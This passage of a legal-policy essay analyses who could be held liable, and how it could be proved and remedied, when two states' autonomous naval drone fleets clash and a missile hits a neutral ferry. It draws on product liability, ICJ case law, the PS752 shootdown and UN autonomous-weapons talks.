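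Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the ferry company can't use it. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also covers only products supplied on the EU market. It could apply if B were a member state that bought its drones from a European company, but it probably wouldn't cover drones exported directly to a foreign navy.

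Suppose that the $100 million is all damage to the ship, and that the missile also injured passengers and burned some of their cars. Against a private builder, the position would be roughly this:

| Claimant | Best claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry company | Negligence or national product liability law | The contractor defence in the United States; the EU directive excludes companies |
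| Injured passenger | The EU directive where it applies, otherwise the same claims as the ferry company | Proving a defect, though a court may presume one |
| Owner of a burned family car | The same as an injured passenger | A van used only for business is not covered by the directive |
| State C, for the cost of the rescue | Negligence | American courts often refuse to make wrongdoers pay for public emergency services |

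The largest loss therefore has the weakest protection in Europe. It would depend on the tort law of whichever country's rules the court applied.

### Two products that are safe alone

So far the claimants have sued only B's builder. Suppose A's fleet also came from a private company, and both fleets passed every test their navies set. Each builder will say its own fleet was sound and the other company's fleet made it dangerous.

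The US Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Several companies had sold the US Navy pumps, turbines and blowers without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos insulation they needed to run. Sailors developed cancer. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn of such a danger if its product requires the added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. A's drones don't require B's drones to work, so the ruling does not cover them. Under the European directive, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products "that can be expected to be used together with the product", but nobody uses two rival fleets together.

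Cars offer a better comparison. In 1966 an American appeals court held that a car maker need not design for collisions, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later another court disagreed, in a case about a Chevrolet Corvair whose steering column had struck the driver's head. It held that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, so the maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Most American courts followed the second ruling. By that reasoning, a drone must behave safely around other unmanned vehicles to count as safe, because navies now expect to meet them.

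A claim of defective design would then depend on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. B's drones could have been designed to withdraw or to wait for a hit before firing back, and A's to try other signals before warning shots. The case against B's builder is stronger because its drones launched the missile. Like the reasonableness test for mistakes, this approach works badly when two adaptive systems together produce an outcome that no sensible testing would have revealed.

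A failure-to-warn claim is easier to prove but less useful. B's builder could satisfy its duty to warn by telling the navy that it had never tested the drones against another fleet. That might have changed the navy's orders, but the ferry's captain would not have seen the warning. Giving the warning would also strengthen the builder's defence under *Boyle*.

Some proposals instead address harm caused by products interacting. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission suggested treating products as one "commercial and technological unit" if their suppliers cooperate. If a victim could show that some part of the unit caused the damage but not which part, all the suppliers would be liable for the full damage. The group had smart homes in mind, where the fault may lie in an alarm, a sensor or an internet service. Suppliers to rival navies do not cooperate, so this proposal would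 not cover the ferry either.

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose a common fund, paid for by the industry, for cases where many interconnected algorithms cause harm that nobody can trace to one of them. Victims would not have to argue over defects, and the proposal fits trading programs or software agents that share a market. Such a fund is hard to imagine for weapons, because the suppliers of states A and B would have to insure each other's customers against war. It would also give a careless company little reason to improve unless its contributions rose with its accidents.

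For the two fleets, design defect seems the best of these rules, provided courts treat encounters with other machines as ordinary use. If both designs were defective, the European directive would let an injured passenger recover full damages from either builder. Software agents may need something closer to a fund, because the next group may come from ten companies, whereas one company had built every agent involved at Hugging Face.

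### Officers, engineers and leaders

Convicting a person requires more than holding a company liable for damages, because the person can go to prison. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals, and three of its rules make a conviction over the ferry unlikely.

War crimes can be committed only in armed conflict. The statute of the International Criminal Court also generally requires intent and knowledge, which its judges have mostly read to mean that a person must at least know the result will happen in the ordinary course of events. An admiral who merely accepts some risk to ferries does not meet that standard. However, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case of 2003 that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so an admiral who knew that his drones often mistook ferries for warships might have been convicted there.

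Only leaders can commit the crime of aggression. The accused must be able to control or direct a state's political or military action, and must have planned, prepared, initiated or carried out an act that is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Nobody planned the drone encounter. A president who responded by bombing B's port would come closer to meeting the definition than anyone who built or deployed the fleets, though a single strike might not be grave enough.

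Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for crimes by his subordinates that he should have known about and failed to stop. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a human under his command had the necessary intent.

National law can punish lesser faults, such as negligent homicide or neglect of duty, but the people punished tend to be those nearest the machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. India similarly dismissed three officers after its accidental missile launch.

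### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does, whether programmer, commander or machine. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they disclosed that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they cannot control what it later learns, much as parents do not control grown children. The commander who sends it out cannot predict its choices, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The machine cannot meaningfully be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

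One reply is that he looks for a single culprit where responsibility is shared. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that officers and civilian leaders set the conditions in which a weapon acts, and that each should answer for their part. This fits the drone case, in which somebody decided that jamming justified warning shots and somebody else approved a fleet that nobody had tested against another fleet. Isaac Taylor (2021) adds that an organisation can be responsible as a group even if no member did enough wrong to deserve serious blame.

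Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that a responsibility gap may remain but deny that it is always objectionable. Society already decides how often a bridge may fail and expects engineers to meet that standard. If a weapon falls short of its own agreed standard, whoever built, approved or misused it is to blame. If it meets the standard and still kills someone, there may be nobody to blame, but that can be acceptable when the weapon puts civilians at less risk than the alternatives would.

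Sparrow's argument is strongest about individual guilt, where the ICC's rules on intent largely support it. It is much weaker as a claim that nobody can be held responsible at all, because states can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect that no employee is to blame for. Simpson and Müller's answer is also weak in practice, because there is no agreed standard yet for how often an armed drone may start a fight by mistake, and the failure rates that would show whether B's fleet met one are held by its builder and its navy.

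## Proving what happened and obtaining a remedy

C has the same difficulty with nearly everything else it must prove. It could have the better legal argument and still get no remedy, because B's navy holds the records or because no court has jurisdiction.

### Who must prove what

In international courts, the state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. The United States lost on self-defence in *Oil Platforms* largely because it could not prove who had fired the missile and laid the mine. C would have to show that the missile that hit its ferry came from one of B's drones, and fragments might be enough to prove that. If C also alleges that B was careless, it has to prove what engineers did or failed to do in a laboratory that nobody from C has entered.

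Courts relax the rule when it would require impossible proof. In 2010 the ICJ decided a claim by Guinea on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a businessman whom the Congolese authorities had detained and expelled. Guinea said that officials had denied him legal safeguards. The Court did not make Guinea prove a negative, because officials who respect such safeguards normally have documents to show it. C could similarly allege that B never tested its drones against another fleet, and leave B to produce the test reports if they exist.

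The ICJ has never set a single standard of proof. In *Bosnian Genocide* it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. C therefore has a tactical reason to claim that B interfered with a ferry's navigation rather than that B used unlawful force. The claim of unlawful force is graver, so the judges may require stronger evidence for it, even though either claim could bring C the same $100 million.

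Judges can also draw inferences when one side controls the evidence, as they did about the minefield in *Corfu Channel*. They are much more reluctant to infer anything from a refusal to disclose. Britain withheld naval orders in that case on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from it. Serbia later supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined Bosnia's request to demand the full text. The Court's Statute allows it to call for documents, but if a state refuses, the Court can only take formal note. It should be more willing to draw inferences from withheld logs, because if a navy's drones record every shot and the navy will not produce the recording, the recording would probably hurt its case.

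### What the logs would have to show

For the ferry, a tribunal would want at least these records from B:

| Record | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Raw sonar recordings | Whether A's shots sounded like a warning, and whether the ferry was audible |
| Each classification, with the software's confidence in it | Whether the drones judged the shots to be an attack or simply answered any shot |
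| Software version and firing rule in use | Whether B's lawyers had reviewed this system or an earlier one |
| Messages to and from shore | Whether an officer could have stopped the launch |
| Track of each missile | Which one hit the ferry, and what it was aimed at |
| Record of who had access to the software | Whether another state had tampered with it |

A's logs matter as much, because the order of events has to be consistent across both sets, which depends on their clocks. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater. If the fleets are three kilometres apart and A fires at noon, B's drones detect the shot two seconds later and might launch one second after that. But if B's clock runs four seconds slow, its log would record the launch at one second before noon, and B would appear to have fired first.

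The side that loses such an exchange loses its drones' logs along with the drones, and then depends on the winner's account of what happened. C is slightly better off, because passenger ships on international voyages must carry a voyage data recorder, which stores the ship's position, its radar picture and the voices on the bridge. Underwater listening stations built to detect nuclear tests might also help. In 2017 two of them picked up a signal from near where the Argentine submarine *San Juan* disappeared. Such stations can give the time and rough position of a large explosion but cannot identify whose missile caused it.

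Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to tell why a trained model fired. They can find part of the explanation by replaying the encounter. They load the same version of the software, feed it the recorded sonar and check that it launches again. Then they delete the warning shots from the recording and rerun it. If the drones now hold their fire, the launch depended on the shots. That is better evidence of causation than a gunner's memory. But investigators need B to hand over the model, and A could use it to learn how to defeat B's fleet. A state's opponent normally receives whatever the state gives the ICJ. Independent experts could run the replay on B's premises and report only the result, but they would have to trust B to give them the right version.

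States have little legal incentive to make any of this easier. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) scored eleven state-attributed cyber operations on five measures of human control, including auditability. An operation gets full marks for auditability only if a log of each action survives and someone outside the deploying unit can review it. No operation scored above 0.70 out of 1 on any measure, and Stuxnet got 0.30 for auditability. The scores are illustrative, and the researchers assumed the worst where public reporting is silent, so a low score may mean that a log exists but is secret, which leaves a claimant no better off than if it were missing.

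They also drafted a treaty clause that would reverse the burden of proof. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for what the system does within its authorised limits, unless the state proves that human control was adequate and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. It is sensible to put the burden on whoever holds the records, but the exception is badly drafted. If the programmed limits match the authorised ones, the clause never covered actions outside them, so it would not apply to a malfunction at all. B still could not use the exception, because its drones did what B had programmed them to do.

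### Three levels of attribution

A related paper, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, divides the proof of who was behind an autonomous cyber operation into three levels:

- technical: forensic evidence shows which state's system acted;
- operational: a deployment record identifies the unit or commander that activated it;
- command: the commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out, and did not take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

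A finding on one level does not imply a finding on another. The researchers apply the scheme to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon. NotPetya was Russian malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Volt Typhoon is a campaign inside American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China. Technical evidence ranges from strong for Stuxnet to weak for Volt Typhoon. The public record does not satisfy the operational or command level in any of the three cases.

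This is a useful checklist for investigators, because people often treat a match between two pieces of code as proof of who gave the order. But it asks too much as a test for state responsibility. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, C need not name the unit that launched B's drones, only show that some organ of B did, and the use of armed drones that only B's navy operates comes close to proving that by itself. The paper accepts that Article 4 is the right basis, so it is odd that it presents a missing deployment record as a failure of legal attribution. Its command level comes from the International Criminal Court's rule on commanders, so it concerns whether an individual is guilty, not whether the state must pay.

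Deployment records would still help C to prove carelessness. The researchers' main proposal is that governments notify a committee of their own legislature within 72 hours of authorising such a system. That would put a record outside the armed forces before anything went wrong. They examined six oversight bodies and found that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. In Britain, France and Australia, the statutes that give these bodies access to secrets exclude current operations. The duty to notify would cover only offensive cyber operations, so two patrols of underwater drones programmed to protect themselves would be exempt.

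### Finding a court

No state has to appear before the ICJ without its consent. A state can consent for a single dispute, in a treaty that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court, or through a general declaration. Fewer than half the members of the United Nations have made such a declaration, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force. Many declarations have exceptions for military matters. India's excludes disputes connected with hostilities and self-defence, and Germany's excludes disputes about deployments of its forces abroad.

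C's best route may be the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives courts and arbitrators compulsory jurisdiction over many disputes about navigation. But Article 298 lets a state exempt disputes about military activities. China, Russia, France and Britain have done so, and the United States never joined the convention. C would probably have no forum for a claim against any of the five over an armed naval patrol.

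A second obstacle arises when only some of the states involved accept a court's jurisdiction. In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. Italy later claimed the gold from the three Allied governments that held it, arguing that Albania had wronged Italy by nationalising the bank. In 1954 the ICJ refused to decide the claim because Albania's responsibility was its "very subject-matter" and Albania was not before the Court. The Court applied this rule, known as the *Monetary Gold* rule, again in 1995, when Portugal sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about East Timor's seabed, because judging the treaty meant judging Indonesia's occupation.

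The rule does not bar every case in which an absent state was also involved. The Court let Nauru sue Australia alone over an administration that Britain and New Zealand had shared, and it ruled on Uganda's conduct in Kisangani although Rwanda had fought there too. So if A refuses to appear, C can still sue B over the missile. B may answer that A attacked first, but the judges could assume this without deciding it, because a right to fire at A would not by itself excuse hitting C.

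If B refuses to appear in court, C would have difficulty suing the ally that sold B the drones. If C accuses the ally of assisting B's wrong, the judges must first find that B committed one, even though B is absent. Nicaragua's case against Germany over support for Israel in Gaza has this structure. Germany's lawyers argued in 2024 that Israel was an indispensable third party, and in September 2026 Germany again asked the judges to throw out the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). C could avoid the problem by relying on a duty that the ally itself owed, such as a duty to examine the drones before selling them.

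Winning does not guarantee payment either. The Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, but when Nicaragua asked it to act on the 1986 judgment, the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua later dropped its claim for compensation.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. Iran expected retaliation but had left its airspace open. It denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted it and blamed human error.

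Iran said in its final report in 2021 that the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had failed to realign its radar after moving the unit. The bearing on the screen was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like an incoming target. According to the report, the operator could not reach his command and fired twice without permission. An automated launcher with the same misaligned radar could have misidentified the airliner in the same way and fired sooner.

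Nobody outside Iran could check most of this, since Iran held the launcher, its crew and the crash site. Experts read the flight recorders in France, but the recording stopped 19 seconds after the first missile exploded and could not show why anyone had fired. In May 2021 an Ontario judge, in a case that Iran did not defend, found that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism. But a month later a forensic team working for the Canadian government found no evidence of premeditation and blamed recklessness and incompetence.

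Iran offered $150,000 for each victim, a total of $26.4 million. Other governments objected that it had set the sum by itself. The Ontario court awarded C$107 million plus interest to relatives of six victims, under an exception to state immunity for terrorism, but to collect it they would have to find Iranian assets. Families have done better against the airline, although it did not shoot down the plane, because the burden of proof is reversed. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline is liable without fault up to a fixed sum per passenger, which was about $180,000 at the time. It is also liable for damages above that sum unless it proves that it was not negligent. An Ontario judge decided in 2024 that Ukraine International Airlines had not proved this, because it had let the flight leave without properly assessing the risk.

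Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the ICJ in July 2023. They base jurisdiction on the 1971 Montreal Convention, which Iran itself had invoked against the United States over Flight 655. They say that Iran failed to take practicable measures to prevent the attack and did not properly investigate or prosecute it. The convention covers people who "unlawfully and intentionally" destroy an aircraft, so to win, the four states must overcome Iran's claim that it acted by mistake. C could not use a comparable treaty, because nobody intended to hit its ferry.

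In 2024 the four states brought a second case, at the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, under the Chicago Convention, whose ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight does not mention intention. ICAO's Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ the following month. Such cases can succeed. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached its obligations over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, shot down above eastern Ukraine in 2014, though Russia appealed too. Almost seven years after the deaths on PS752, the states have mainly litigated who may hear the dispute, and there appears to be no international judgment on Iran's responsibility as of early December 2026.

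### What C could recover

The full reparation that a wrongdoing state owes can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, which B cannot do for a burned ferry. Compensation covers damage that can be measured in money, including lost profits that the claimant can establish. For C that would mean the cost of the repairs and the rescue, the passengers' injuries and perhaps the lost sailings. Satisfaction, such as an apology, addresses the affront to C as a state. A court may also require B to guarantee that it will not repeat the wrong. C might value a promise to change B's firing rule more than the money, because the ferry still has to cross the same water.

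The rule on amounts is short. Article 36 requires compensation for "any financially assessable damage" and gives no method. Shao, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, calls the general rules "strikingly thin and abstract". In 2025 the International Law Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2025) became an active project under the Latvian lawyer Mārtiņš Paparinskis, whose first report appeared in March 2026. The debate that July shows what the project could settle for C. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, takes up several of the report's questions:

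- **Causation.** He would not pick one word, such as "directness" or "foreseeability", but would work out when each factor governs and what proof it needs. C's claim against A, whose shots hit nothing, depends on exactly this.
- **Excuses.** He supports Chile's proposal to include Article 27(b), which leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must still pay. Clear conditions would help C if B successfully pleaded force majeure. They would help with a reasonable mistake only if the Commission also decided that the clause covers mistakes.
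- **Very large awards.** He backs a safeguard against "crippling compensation". $100 million would not cripple most states with an armed drone fleet, but the bill for a war that began by accident might.
- **Interest.** He wants the Commission to consider cases in which interest exceeds the original sum, and doubts that compound interest belongs in this field.

Interest matters when cases are slow. The Congo waited almost 23 years for its award against Uganda. At 5 percent over 23 years, C's $100 million would earn $115 million in simple interest, or about $207 million if compounded. The Commission has no draft rules yet. Oyarzábal would tailor compensation to the obligation breached, which would probably take longer than writing one general rule but would be more useful to C, provided the Commission considers weapons as well as investors.

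### Making responsibility workable

Several older arrangements could fix particular failures. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's passing ships, or to launch objects towards them. It requires notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that endanger navigation. The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

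In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It would address the misreading that started the fight between A and B. The two navies could agree on a sound that means "keep away", ban warning shots by unmanned vehicles, and have drones withdraw when they meet jamming. The agreement would also make a later case much easier, because nobody would need to decide whether A's shots were a use of force if a treaty prohibited them. The 1972 text would need changes to do this, because it defines a warship as having a commander and a crew. An agreement between A and B would give C no rights of its own, but a breach would be good evidence of carelessness.

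A treaty could address the missing evidence by requiring each drone to keep synchronised logs and its navy to store them for some years. The navy could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each file with a neutral body. An altered file would no longer match its fingerprint, and the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents. B could still withhold the file, so the treaty would also need to let judges presume the worst about missing records. Drones on long patrols would need a buoy that carries the log and floats free if the drone sinks. Civil aviation rules let several states take part in an investigation, which shows that rivals can share such information, but the rules exclude military aircraft.

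Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the missile crisis. A hotline cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts four minutes, but B can use it in the hours afterwards to explain what happened, which can stop A's government from bombing a port out of ignorance. This only works if B calls. When India's missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. B's lawyers may advise against calling because an early admission can also serve as evidence. A treaty could reduce that problem by providing that a prompt warning does not count as an admission of liability.

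### The UN text on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Their expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a section on accountability. It says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states should provide understandable controls, instructions and training to reduce "unintended engagements". They must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law of armed conflict.

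These clauses would partly solve the evidence problem, because an investigation creates a file. But the investigation is internal, and the draft does not require B to show C the file or to keep logs. Only a possible violation of the law of armed conflict triggers an investigation, so a clash between two fleets in peacetime may not lead to one.

The draft does not mention encounters between autonomous systems. Its closest provision is a call for "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", which a conscientious navy could read as including foreign drones. Another provision, that states should limit how many engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, might also help, though it was not written for such encounters. If each of B's drones had needed human approval after its first missile, they would have fired fewer.

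The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the agreed elements cover a description of the weapons, the law of armed conflict, human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability. He does not mention interaction. Austria complained that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye also understands the text to allow autonomous self-protection within limits that a human has authorised, which is exactly how B's lawyers would describe their firing rule.

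The parties then met in Geneva in November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. Early on 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that decisions need consensus and that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

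The two years could be long enough to add a paragraph on testing weapons against other states' autonomous systems, which would place little burden on governments and reveal none of their code. The mandate makes anything broader unlikely. Stanciuc reports that the instrument is to fall under the law of armed conflict, but A and B were at peace until their drones met.
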